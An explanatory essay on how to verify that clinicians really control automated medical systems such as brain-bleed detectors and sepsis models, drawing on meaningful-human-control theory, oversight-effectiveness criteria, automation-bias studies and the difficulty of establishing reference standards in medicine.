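# Verifying human control over automated medical systems

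## What does it mean for a person to control an automated medical system?

A person controls an automated medical system if they can notice that it is going wrong and change what happens as a result. These systems are software or machines that produce a medical judgement, a piece of text or an action, with or without someone's approval. Examples include programs that look for bleeding on brain scans, programs that write up consultations, and surgical robots. Hospitals that use such systems, and the companies that sell them, often state that a clinician remains in control. Verifying human control means looking for evidence for or against that claim, and the evidence needed depends on how one interprets the claim.

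For example, a radiologist at a British teleradiology company reads urgent head scans sent in by hospitals elsewhere. Before she opens a scan, software searches it for bleeding inside the skull. If the software detects a bleed, she sees a flag in her list of waiting scans and an extra image with the suspect area marked. Otherwise she sees no flag. She looks at the scan, writes her report and signs it.

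*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes such a set-up at Medica, a company that has used a program called qER since the end of 2020. Thirty radiologists re-examined 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals and found bleeds on 112 of them. The software had detected 96 of these, missed 16 and raised 69 false alarms. About 58 per cent of flagged scans therefore had a bleed, and almost 99 per cent of unflagged scans did not. Nine of the missed bleeds were in the subarachnoid space, the thin layer of fluid around the brain, and nearly all of these were tiny. Patient movement in the scanner, tumours and calcified tissue caused most of the false alarms. The audit may overstate the software's accuracy somewhat, since the auditors could see its answer while they judged it and four of the paper's seven authors worked for its manufacturer.

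To be in control, the radiologist would have to look at the scan itself and have time to do so properly. She would have to know that an unflagged scan can still hide a thin film of blood, and that movement can produce a false alarm. She would have to be free to contradict the software. Her report would also have to reach the treating doctors before they acted on the scan, for instance before they gave a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone who is already bleeding. Her signature does not establish that any of these conditions were met, and neither does the audit. The auditors had the original reports, but Pettet and colleagues compared the software only with the auditors' verdicts, so the paper does not show how many of the software's 16 missed bleeds the signing radiologists had caught.

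### Advising, drafting and acting

qER advises. The radiologist receives a hint and writes her own report, much as a physician might receive a risk score or a suggested treatment and then decide what to prescribe.

Other systems draft text for a clinician to sign. In November 2026 the company a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that looks for 182 findings on CT scans, including head scans, and supplies a list from which a hospital's reporting system can prepare a draft. The company states that the physician reviews the complete scan independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Aidoc (2026), announcing a product that drafts chest X-ray reports, acknowledges that clinicians may rely too heavily on such drafts and promises to preserve their "oversight and final approval". Both companies are describing how they intend people to work, and such claims need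 checking. Drafting also changes the reviewer's task to correcting existing text, where nothing on the page marks an omission. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that what a generated summary leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

When a system only gives advice or drafts, a person can approve or reject each output before it affects a patient. Systems that act unless someone stops them don't allow this case-by-case review. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that issues breast-screening reports on normal examinations without a radiologist directly reviewing them. A person may still oversee such a system by sampling its reports or switching it off, but the reports go to patients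 without anyone approving each one first.

One product can combine these arrangements. If a department sorts its waiting list by the software's flags, each flagged scan pushes the others back, and no one approves the new order. The radiologist still makes the final diagnosis, but she may have no control over the order in which she reads the scans. A patient whose bleed the software missed may wait longer for the radiologist who would have seen it.

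### An idea from the weapons debate

"Meaningful human control" is an ethical standard under which people should keep enough real influence over a system to be responsible for what it does. The term came into use in arguments about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. An early source is Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group about its own government's policy. Ministers had assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise excluded very little, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It added that the defence ministry's doctrine treated an aircraft firing based on its sensors alone as potentially legal. For every individual attack, the group wanted a person to have adequate information about the target and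 why the system had suggested it, to start the attack by a positive action, and to be accountable for the outcome.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) argue that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

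Many states liked the phrase. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) write in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let negotiators avoid the old dispute over what "autonomous" means. But its looseness also caused confusion. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could no longer tell whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of it. Control is similarly ambiguous in hospitals, where a clinician might control the report on one scan (the most the night radiologist controls), the order of the queue, the threshold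 at which the software turns a probability into a flag, or the decision to keep using the product.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) examine what meaningful human control requires and give three reasons why a person's presence in the process, which engineers call being "in the loop", is not enough.

A person overseeing an automated system may be able to influence only part of the process, and perhaps not the part that matters most morally, or she may lack the information and options to do anything useful. An example from earlier writing on weapons is someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on. A radiologist who saw only the software's marked image and an "accept" button would be in much the same position.

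A person can also affect the outcome without controlling it, because she cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can and cannot do. For example, the radiologist may have the full scan and full authority but be tired, or believe that the software finds every bleed.

Their remaining reason concerns blame. Some forms of legal liability need only a causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. It is unfair to hold someone responsible who lacked these, and courts may refuse to do it. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

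On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system could, in principle, remain under meaningful human control without a person reviewing every case. They hold that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control, and they propose two conditions for this: "tracking" human reasons and "tracing" outcomes back to a person who understands the system.

### Automation bias and override

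Experimental psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, as a tired or over-trusting radiologist might. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read twenty scans of brain arteries twice, once with software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the cases, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. If a radiologist does not report a harmless spot when working alone but reports it as an aneurysm when the software marks it, the software is the likely reason.

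An override is the reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output. A radiologist overrides a false alarm by inspecting a spot the software marked and disagreeing, but to override a miss she has to find something the software did not mark. She will do that only if she searches the whole scan as she would without the software.

Some failures involve no disagreement between the clinician and the system. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and co-workers on "false confirmation", in which a clinician forms a mistaken first impression, the system agrees with it, and the clinician looks no further. This happens in an estimated 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Even at the lower estimate, a record of overrides shows only some of the occasions when control was needed.

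### How medicine took up the term

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed how writers on health had used the concept of meaningful human control. They searched five databases for work published up to September 2021, added a collection of AI ethics guidelines, and ended with 42 records, the oldest from 2016. They then labelled each of the 168 passages that mentioned the concept according to the purposes, conditions and people it specified. In every category the most common label was "unspecified", which covered between 103 and 161 passages, and 28 of the 42 records devoted no more than a paragraph or two to the idea. Because the search required the exact phrase, it excluded studies of the same problem under names such as "oversight". The review therefore does not show that nobody had studied whether clinicians catch errors.

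Hille and colleagues sort the material into enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it. Designers appear most often as the people who enable control (19 mentions), followed by legislators (6). Clinicians appear most often as those who exercise it (25), followed by patients (5) and designers (4). The role expected of clinicians varies considerably. With surgical robots, it ranges from steering the instruments directly to monitoring a machine and choosing among the strategies it generates.

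Although writers had asked for human control for years, the reviewers found almost no mention of who should evaluate it, meaning who should find out whether control exists or existed. The only evaluator they could code was "executive authority", which appeared twice, once in relation to autonomous weapons and once in relation to the legal regulation of automated systems in general. Neither mention assigned the task to anyone in medicine.

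The review closes with two warnings. The first is about what Hille and colleagues call the theoretical gap. People cite meaningful human control as if it were a finished concept, but in health no one has worked out how it connects to particular settings, to the many people involved in a treatment and to their differing values. The second is about the labelling gap, the danger that a hospital or company will treat the label itself as the justification for using a system. They add that using a system in a given ward may be irresponsible even if it is under meaningful human control, because control and justified use are separate questions. In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, a blog post for general readers, Hille, Hummel and Braun call the abuse of the label "MHC-washing", after greenwashing.

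Later work has filled in parts of the theory. The 2024 handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce has chapters on the virtues of carers, legal responsibility when doctors use AI support, and robotic surgery. *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, a 2024 interview study with German medical students, describes a view in which the clinician is "the one controlling", who always questions the output and judges whether it fits the individual patient. This view makes one person solely responsible for control at the moment of decision, a narrow focus that Hille and colleagues wanted to widen.

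Omeljančiuk and colleagues offer the fullest recent account. They build on physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino's "internal morality of medicine", the view that the good of the sick person defines medical practice from within. A clinician has to answer what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help with diagnosis and with listing the options, but they argue that it cannot supply the practical judgement about a particular life that the last question needs. In their scheme, human oversight is the assigned activity of monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and it serves to establish whether the system is safe to operate. Meaningful human control concerns whether using the system is right for the particular patient.

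Omeljančiuk and colleagues derive five requirements from this. Clinical judgement must take precedence over the output. No workflow may force acceptance, for example by moving on automatically when the radiologist agrees and requiring a written reason only when she disagrees. Clinicians must understand enough about an output to see where it does not fit, patients must know that AI is involved, and clinicians must keep the choice of which available tools to use. The workflow rule is the most useful for verification, because an inspector could sit at the workstation and compare the effort of agreeing and disagreeing, while the other four are harder to test. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that hospitals, professional societies and licensing bodies should put the requirements into practice, but they give no measure for deciding whether a hospital has succeeded and present no data of their own.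 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account would leave open whether software may issue normal screening reports on its own, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues' account seems to rule this out, since no clinician interprets the result for the patient.

### Three claims inside one sentence

The statement "a clinician remains in control" can mean that the hospital has assigned a clinician to control the system, that the clinician is able to control it, or that the clinician's control prevents harm. A hospital can assign a clinician who is unable to control the system, and a clinician who is able to control it may still fail to prevent harm.

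Documents can establish whether a person has been assigned to control the system. A protocol names the radiologist, a rota puts her on duty, and a signature shows that she completed the report. European law already requires such an assignment for high-risk systems. In the head-scan case, the radiologist has clearly been assigned, and that would still be true if she signed every report without opening the scan.

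A person's ability to control an automated medical system depends on what she can notice and what she can change. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective multicentre study, gives grounds for optimism about noticing, because the radiologists diagnosed all 45 of the brain bleeds that the software missed. They also missed 12 bleeds themselves, all of which the software detected. Radiologists with more scans to read and less time might do worse than those in the study. Noticing an error also changes nothing if the correct report arrives after treatment has begun.

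Human control does not always prevent harm to patients. The auditors at Medica described none of the software's 16 missed bleeds as significant, so a radiologist who caught every one might have changed little for those patients. Control can also cause harm when the person with the final say rejects a correct finding. Ficuciello and co-workers, quoted by Hille and colleagues, argue that in some surgical emergencies the patient's good may require giving up meaningful human control and letting a robot proceed by itself. Nor do good outcomes prove that anyone was in control. A department whose radiologists sign without looking would also record few injuries, as long as its software stayed accurate.

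## Which criteria would show that control is effective?

Researchers have proposed two kinds of criteria for effective control. The first concerns the conditions for control, namely whether the clinician knows enough, has time, and can change what happens. The second concerns results, such as how many errors the clinician leaves uncorrected and how many patients come to harm. An inspector can check the conditions during routine operation, but measuring results requires cases in which the system was wrong and a way to establish that it was.

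### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help, accept that he should go out, and still be unable to. His behaviour doesn't respond to the reasons he recognises, so under the theory he isn't responsible for staying inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

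Tracking means that a system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test for the facts comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A bleed detector tracks bleeding if, across a wide range of scans, it would flag a scan with a bleed and would not flag a scan without one. A program that told wolves from huskies without a mistake failed this test because it did so by checking for snow in the background. A bleed detector could similarly do well at one hospital by, for example, learning to recognise the scanner that the hospital uses for emergencies. High accuracy at a single site is therefore weak evidence of tracking. Accuracy across scans that differ in scanner, patient group and type of bleed is better evidence. Since such systems work with probabilities, someone also has to decide how reliable they must be.

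Suppose a stroke team would rather check ten false alarms than miss one bleed before giving clot-dissolving drugs. If the hospital can lower the threshold for flagging a scan, and the software then flags more doubtful scans, the software tracks the team's reasons. If the provider has fixed the threshold, the software tracks the provider's reasons instead. The definition allows this because the relevant reasons may be those of designers, legislators or others. Testing the software cannot settle whose moral reasons count, or which ones. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians about decision support software, notes that both must be established to apply the condition.

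A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. He controls the weapon and is to blame. Likewise, a hospital would be in control of its software if it raised the threshold to save staff time, knowing that the software would miss more bleeds.

Tracing requires that at least one person among those who design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name refers to tracing responsibility back in time. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

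To satisfy the tracing condition, the same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. A provider's engineers might know that their software misses thin films of blood but assume that this is the radiologist's responsibility. The radiologist might accept that she answers for her report but believe that the software finds every bleed. In that case, nobody satisfies the condition.

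To look for evidence of tracing, an inspector could ask the hospital to name the person responsible, then ask her what errors the software typically makes and what she would have to answer for if it failed. A job description would not be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a strict legal duty fails to produce control if the people who bear it don't regard the system's actions as their own, for example because they lack training. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a more formal approach for automated cars, using a model that scores how far each person who could influence the vehicle can exert meaningful control.

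### Four conditions for the person who oversees

The tracing condition can be satisfied by one informed person involved in either designing the system or using it on the ward. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus instead on the person assigned to oversee the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that the overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible for what happens, so the paper summarises effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

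Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch doesn't have it, and neither does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores their input by default. This is the easiest condition to test, because an inspector can try the intervention. For example, the inspector could ask a radiologist to reject a flag on a test scan, then check whether and how quickly the change reaches the screen where the stroke team reads the report. Liu and Xu (2025) likewise require in *Human-controllable AI* that when a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the tool must let the physician change it and the changed result must take effect.

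Epistemic access means the radiologist knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow if she did. She may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, provided she knows enough to reduce the risk. Evidence could come from checking what her screen displays and testing her on the software's known weaknesses. It also matters when she sees the output. Sterz and colleagues warn that a machine's answer acts as an anchor, which makes people notice whatever agrees with it. A log showing that radiologists form a view before the flag appears would count in the department's favour, although experiments would have to show whether this order of work helps.

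A clinician has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take away this ability, and so can a task so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Rotas, the number of scans per shift and the length of uninterrupted monitoring are therefore relevant evidence.

A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk and gives suitable weight to other interests, such as those of patients and colleagues. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so an inspector has to look at what the job rewards. A radiologist whose department judges her by scans per hour has a reason to accept whatever the software proposes. Making her answerable for her decisions may make her more attentive, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a doubtful output pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on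 workshops and the psychology of work, says that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. They also acknowledge that the links between particular workplace factors and the four conditions still need considerable empirical research. Until then, training certificates and reasonable working hours make effective control more plausible but do not demonstrate it.

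Another difficulty with the knowledge condition is that it can be read in two ways, and both are flawed as tests of control. The strict reading requires the radiologist to know that a risk is present, so any bleed she misses proves that she lacked epistemic access to it. The condition then always predicts success, but nobody can check in advance whether she meets it. If the condition requires only that she have the scan, the training and the time, an inspector can check it, but she can meet it and still miss a bleed.

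### Fewer and less severe harms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system's operation less likely and less severe. It describes three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the one before.

The least demanding criterion is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A hospital could show this by switching the software off for a day and checking that urgent scans still get read in time. Error detection requires more, because the system keeps running and the person has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. To demonstrate it, a hospital needs outputs it knows are wrong, either because they conflict with a reference standard or because someone planted the errors. Synergy requires the person to override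 wrong outputs and rely on right ones often enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone. To show synergy, a hospital needs to measure the performance of the system alone, the clinician alone, and both together on comparable cases.

Their framework also helps to explain why monitoring fails. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. A radiologist may miss a bleed because the viewer failed to load some images, because she overlooked a bright line, or because she mistook the line for calcified tissue, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

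One of Gaube and colleagues' examples is software that detects bleeding on head scans. The radiologist overrides individual outputs, clinical safety officers look for patterns across many outputs, a governance committee may restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. A fall in harm might therefore be due to the committee, even if the radiologists who sign the reports catch few of the software's errors. A hospital that claims its radiologists are in control would need evidence about the radiologists specifically.

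"Less likely" also needs a comparison. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest that oversight may count as successful if the clinician with the system performs either better than the system alone or no worse than the clinician alone. In their own experiment, in which physicians listened to heart sounds, the results passed one of these tests and failed the other.

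Each test has weaknesses when used alone. A hospital could pass the comparison with the system alone by buying poor software, which is easier to beat. In the comparison with the unassisted clinician, radiologists can pass by ignoring the software altogether or, if it is more accurate than they are, by signing everything it produces. Requiring both tests would rule out blind acceptance, because a team that always agrees with the software cannot beat it.

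### Feeling in control

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, propose to measure meaningful human control through three components. One is experienced control, meaning whether people feel that they have it, which researchers can find out with questionnaires and interviews. Another is whether the behaviour of the whole team, human and machine, complies with ethical guidelines, meaning explicit rules such as laws and codes of conduct. The remaining component is whether the team's behaviour complies with the person's own moral values. This is separate because someone can be disrespectful or dishonest without breaking a rule, and researchers can assess it by asking people whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate.

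Researchers explored how much control seven Dutch health professionals felt they had in a simulated pandemic. Under time pressure and with too few beds, each participant had to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Participants worked first alone and then with three kinds of software: one that advised, one that divided the patients between itself and the participant, and one that decided everything according to values the participant had stated beforehand. No validated questionnaire for control in such teams existed, so the researchers wrote eight statements and used participants' responses to them to start conversations.

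With the advising software, the participants reported adequate control and judged their decisions to be in line with the guidelines and their own values. In the same interviews, many said they took advice that differed from their opinion as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do. "All those other doctors probably know best", one of them said. But the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds.

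The participants felt in control while deferring to a source they had misunderstood. The evidence comes from interviews with seven people, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the changed decisions were worse. But it suggests why feeling in control is weak evidence of effective control. The advising software left every final decision to the participant, and that may be enough to produce the feeling, whatever the decision is based on. Asking people whether the outcome matched their values doesn't solve the problem, because the advice may already have influenced their view of what was right. Compliance with written guidelines is stronger evidence, since an outsider can compare each decision with the rule.

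A feeling of having no control is more informative than a feeling of having it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study using a simulated drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A hospital should take it seriously when radiologists say they can't keep up with the software, but when they say they feel in control, it still has to check that they are.

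### An invented department

In a hypothetical hospital, radiologists read 1,000 head scans with the help of software. A later expert review finds that 100 of the scans show a bleed. An inspector has found that the hospital meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, on the loose reading. The radiologists see the complete scans, know the software's weaknesses, have enough time and sleep, and gain nothing by agreeing with the software. Their reports reach the treating doctors before treatment begins. In a survey, all the radiologists say they feel in control.

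The software flags 90 of the 100 bleeds and misses 10. The radiologists report 89 of the flagged bleeds, wrongly rejecting one, and find 3 of the 10 that the software missed, for a total of 92. In a trial, the same radiologists read the same kind of scans without software, so the hospital knows that they would have found 95 bleeds unaided: 87 of those the software flags and 8 of those it misses. In this simplified example, the radiologists dismiss every false alarm, so only missed bleeds matter.

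Doctors using the software find 92 bleeds, which is more than the software finds alone (90) but fewer than the doctors find alone (95). With the software, they find 2 bleeds they would otherwise have missed but miss 5 they would otherwise have found, perhaps because they search unflagged scans less thoroughly. Although all the conditions for control are present, the doctors fail to catch 7 of the 10 bleeds the software misses.

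Now the provider updates the software, which finds 97 of the 100 bleeds in a similar set of scans. The radiologists report 95 of those 97 and 1 of the 3 that the software missed.

| Bleeds found, out of 100 | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 97 |
| Radiologists alone | 95 | 95 |
| Radiologists with software | 92 | 96 |

After the update, the department still passes only one of the two tests, but it is now the other one. The radiologists' training, hours and authority have not changed, and they still catch roughly a third of the software's misses. A hospital that reported only one test could therefore describe the same level of vigilance as a success or a failure.

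Measuring harm could change the verdict again. Before the update, the radiologists caught only 3 of the 10 bleeds that the software missed. If those 3 were the only ones that would have altered treatment, and the flagged bleed they rejected was tiny, the radiologists prevented all the harm that the software's misses could have caused. If the 3 were instead the harmless ones, they caught the same number of bleeds but prevented none of that harm.

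### Does control have to improve results?

Some would say that control is not worth having unless it makes the combined decisions more accurate. Oversight exists to protect people, and Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that it should not be an end in itself. They report criticism by Green, who examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Without such evidence, a human reviewer may serve mainly to make a flawed system look acceptable. It is also ironic to have people oversee a machine bought because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In the invented department after the update, the software alone would have found one more bleed per hundred, so anyone who wants radiologists to keep the final say needs a reason that justifies missing it.

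One answer is that the radiologists remove false alarms, which the count of missed bleeds leaves out. Accuracy depends on which errors one counts and how heavily one weights them. But even if the software did better on both missed bleeds and false alarms, defenders of human control would still have several replies.

The oldest of these criteria concerns responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system that fails to track human reasons is not under meaningful human control, even if it is efficient and achieves worthy goals. Writers on health also often connect control with responsibility. Among the passages Hille and colleagues reviewed, those that gave a purpose for meaningful human control most often named alignment with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) and the attribution of responsibility (22). On this view, a radiologist who rejects a correct flag has still exercised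 control, though badly, because we can ask her why she did it and expect an answer.

This shows that control and accuracy are different, but not that a hospital should accept more missed bleeds so that someone can answer for them. A patient with an undetected bleed gains little from knowing whom to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, rather than to assign blame afterwards. If years of records showed that such people made outcomes worse, the responsibility argument would be much weaker.

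Human control can also serve as a backup. A radiologist who adds nothing on a normal day may be the only person who can read scans when the software breaks down or starts to fail on images from a new scanner. Such days are rare, so this benefit barely affects average accuracy. It is still a good argument for human control, provided that the hospital tests handover and doesn't assume that its radiologists have kept their skills.

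Patients' values provide a different kind of criterion. Hille and colleagues point out that individual preferences are fundamentally important in medicine, unlike in the debate about weapons. For example, software might correctly identify a bleed and recommend an operation that would probably prolong the patient's life, but the surgeon overrides the recommendation because the patient has said she wants no more surgery. If the hospital judges the override by survival alone, it will record a mistake. If it takes her refusal into account, it will recognize the override as a proper use of human control.

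Those who insist on better results could count respect for the patient's wishes as a result. That seems right, but scans and death records would then not be enough to judge an override, because they don't record what she wanted. Her wishes also bear only on whether to operate, not on whether the scan shows blood, so counting them as a result supports human control over treatment much more strongly than over detection.

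Patients have an interest in control even before anyone knows how accurate a system is, because they have to consent to its use. Hille and colleagues quote writers on robotic surgery who argue that patients may need to know when the surgeon can override the robot. This matters most when such robots are new and there are no reliable statistics about their behaviour. Patients can't compare success rates then, and the surgeon's power to intervene is part of what they agree to.

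What a hospital has to prove therefore depends on its stated purpose for control. *Don't blame me* draws a similar distinction, suggesting that the overseer's knowledge and influence may matter less when oversight exists mainly to improve performance than when it exists to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. A hospital that defends its reviewers on grounds of responsibility or consent needs evidence that they could understand and intervene. If it tells patients that the reviewers make care safer, it still needs evidence about results, despite the replies above.

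The idea that a person should always have the final say is hardest to defend in emergencies. Ficuciello and co-workers consider letting the machine proceed in some surgical emergencies. In aviation, pilots already defer by default to an automatic system that steers two aircraft apart when they are seconds from colliding. They can override it, and there are policies for when they should, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the pilot should still establish beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have others inspect it for him. If he neglects this, he may be to blame for a collision that he could no longer prevent. A surgical department following this example would have to decide in advance in which emergencies the robot may proceed, show that it does better than a surgeon in those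 seconds, and record who made the decision and how a surgeon can still stop the robot.

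## Why is control harder to verify in healthcare than in other fields?

To show that a clinician catches a system's errors, a hospital must compare the system's outputs with a reference standard, such as another test, the patient's later course, or expert judgment. In medicine, the reference standard often comes late, experts may dispute it, and for many patients nobody obtains one. Even a perfect standard would not show what would have happened if the clinician had decided differently, or whether she was following the patient's wishes.

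### Experts disagree about the right answer

Oncologists choose some lung cancer drugs based on the share of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 cases, and all three agreed on 124 (62 per cent). Any two of them agreed 75 per cent of the time. If a pathologist overrides the software's score, her colleagues may therefore disagree about whether she corrected an error or made one.

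Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new imaging method, cites figures for pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies they had reported six months earlier. Their two readings agreed 92 per cent of the time for invasive cancer, 84 per cent for cancer confined to the milk ducts, and only 53 per cent for benign samples with atypia (abnormal-looking cells). So the reference standard is weakest in borderline cases, where a clinician is most likely to want the software's help.

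Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is harder still, because no single test determines who has it. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave intensive care specialists five written cases and found that their diagnoses varied widely. *Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* covers 6,925 patients in children's intensive care units. Of these, 706 had severe sepsis according to the treating physician or a set of research criteria, but only 301 (43 per cent) had it according to both. Agreement ranged from 31 per cent in North America to 85 per cent in South America. Across all the patients screened it was 94 per cent, because most had severe sepsis by neither standard. A hospital that quoted only the 94 per cent would make its reference standard look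 much more reliable than it is.

Some studies find better agreement. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, raters' agreement on whether critically ill patients were septic scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the same raters agreed only slightly on whether an infection was suspected, which is part of the diagnosis.

Whether a doctor's decision counts as correct depends as much on the definition of the disease as on the expert who judges it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. They applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found 5,832 cases of sepsis under one, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the strictest. A doctor who dismissed a warning about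 a patient who met only one definition would be wrong under that definition and right under the other two.

Researchers also have to decide whether to evaluate by patient or by prediction. Epic's model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, so a doctor might dismiss three warnings about a patient with sepsis and act on the fourth. She has recognised the sepsis if researchers count by patient, but made three errors and one correct decision if they count by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It uses a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a case with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a case without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's accuracy was 0.86 using each patient's highest prediction and 0.62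 using every prediction.

A panel of experts can settle disagreements over a diagnosis. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists each read 240 slides independently, then met several times to agree on a diagnosis for every slide. Their agreed diagnosis is still an opinion, and few hospitals could convene such a panel for their daily overrides. Without some agreed answer, a hospital cannot show error detection or synergy.

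### Patients who test negative often get no further test

A woman with a suspicious mammogram usually has a biopsy, which shows within days or weeks whether she has cancer. If neither the software nor the radiologist finds anything suspicious, a woman goes home without a biopsy, because it would hurt her and almost certainly find nothing. If both missed a cancer, she may not find out until she feels a lump or has her next screening, perhaps years later. By then, the hospital may have replaced the software and the radiologist may have left.

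Hospitals are therefore much more likely to learn about the errors their clinicians catch than about the errors their clinicians miss. In the hypothetical department, the software and the radiologists both missed 7 bleeds, and the inspector knew about them only because experts had reread every scan. Without that review, and if none of the 7 patients came back, the hospital would know only about the 3 software misses that its radiologists had caught, so the radiologists would appear to have caught every software miss.

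The remedy is to check a sample of the negatives, as the auditors at Medica did. This is expensive, and more so when errors are rarer. Re-reading also works only where an image or specimen still exists. A doctor who decides at the bedside that a patient doesn't have sepsis leaves no scan to re-examine later.

### Treatment hides what would have happened

A patient's recovery may not show whether a doctor was right to accept or dismiss a software warning, because nobody sees the result of the other decision. Suppose a man recovering from an operation has a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and software warns that he may have sepsis. His doctor thinks he is dehydrated, dismisses the warning and gives him fluids but no antibiotics. If he recovers, he may never have had an infection, or his body may have defeated one without help. If the doctor had accepted the warning and he had recovered on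 antibiotics, she would still not know whether he had needed them.

Comparing groups of patients isn't enough to show whether doctors were right to dismiss warnings. Suppose doctors receive warnings about 100 patients, treat 60 of them and dismiss the warnings about the other 40. Nine of the treated patients die (15 per cent), as do two of the others (5 per cent). It is more likely that the doctors treated the patients who looked sicker than that dismissing warnings saves lives. To judge the 40 overrides, the hospital would need to know how many of those patients would have died if the doctors had treated them, and its records don't contain that number.

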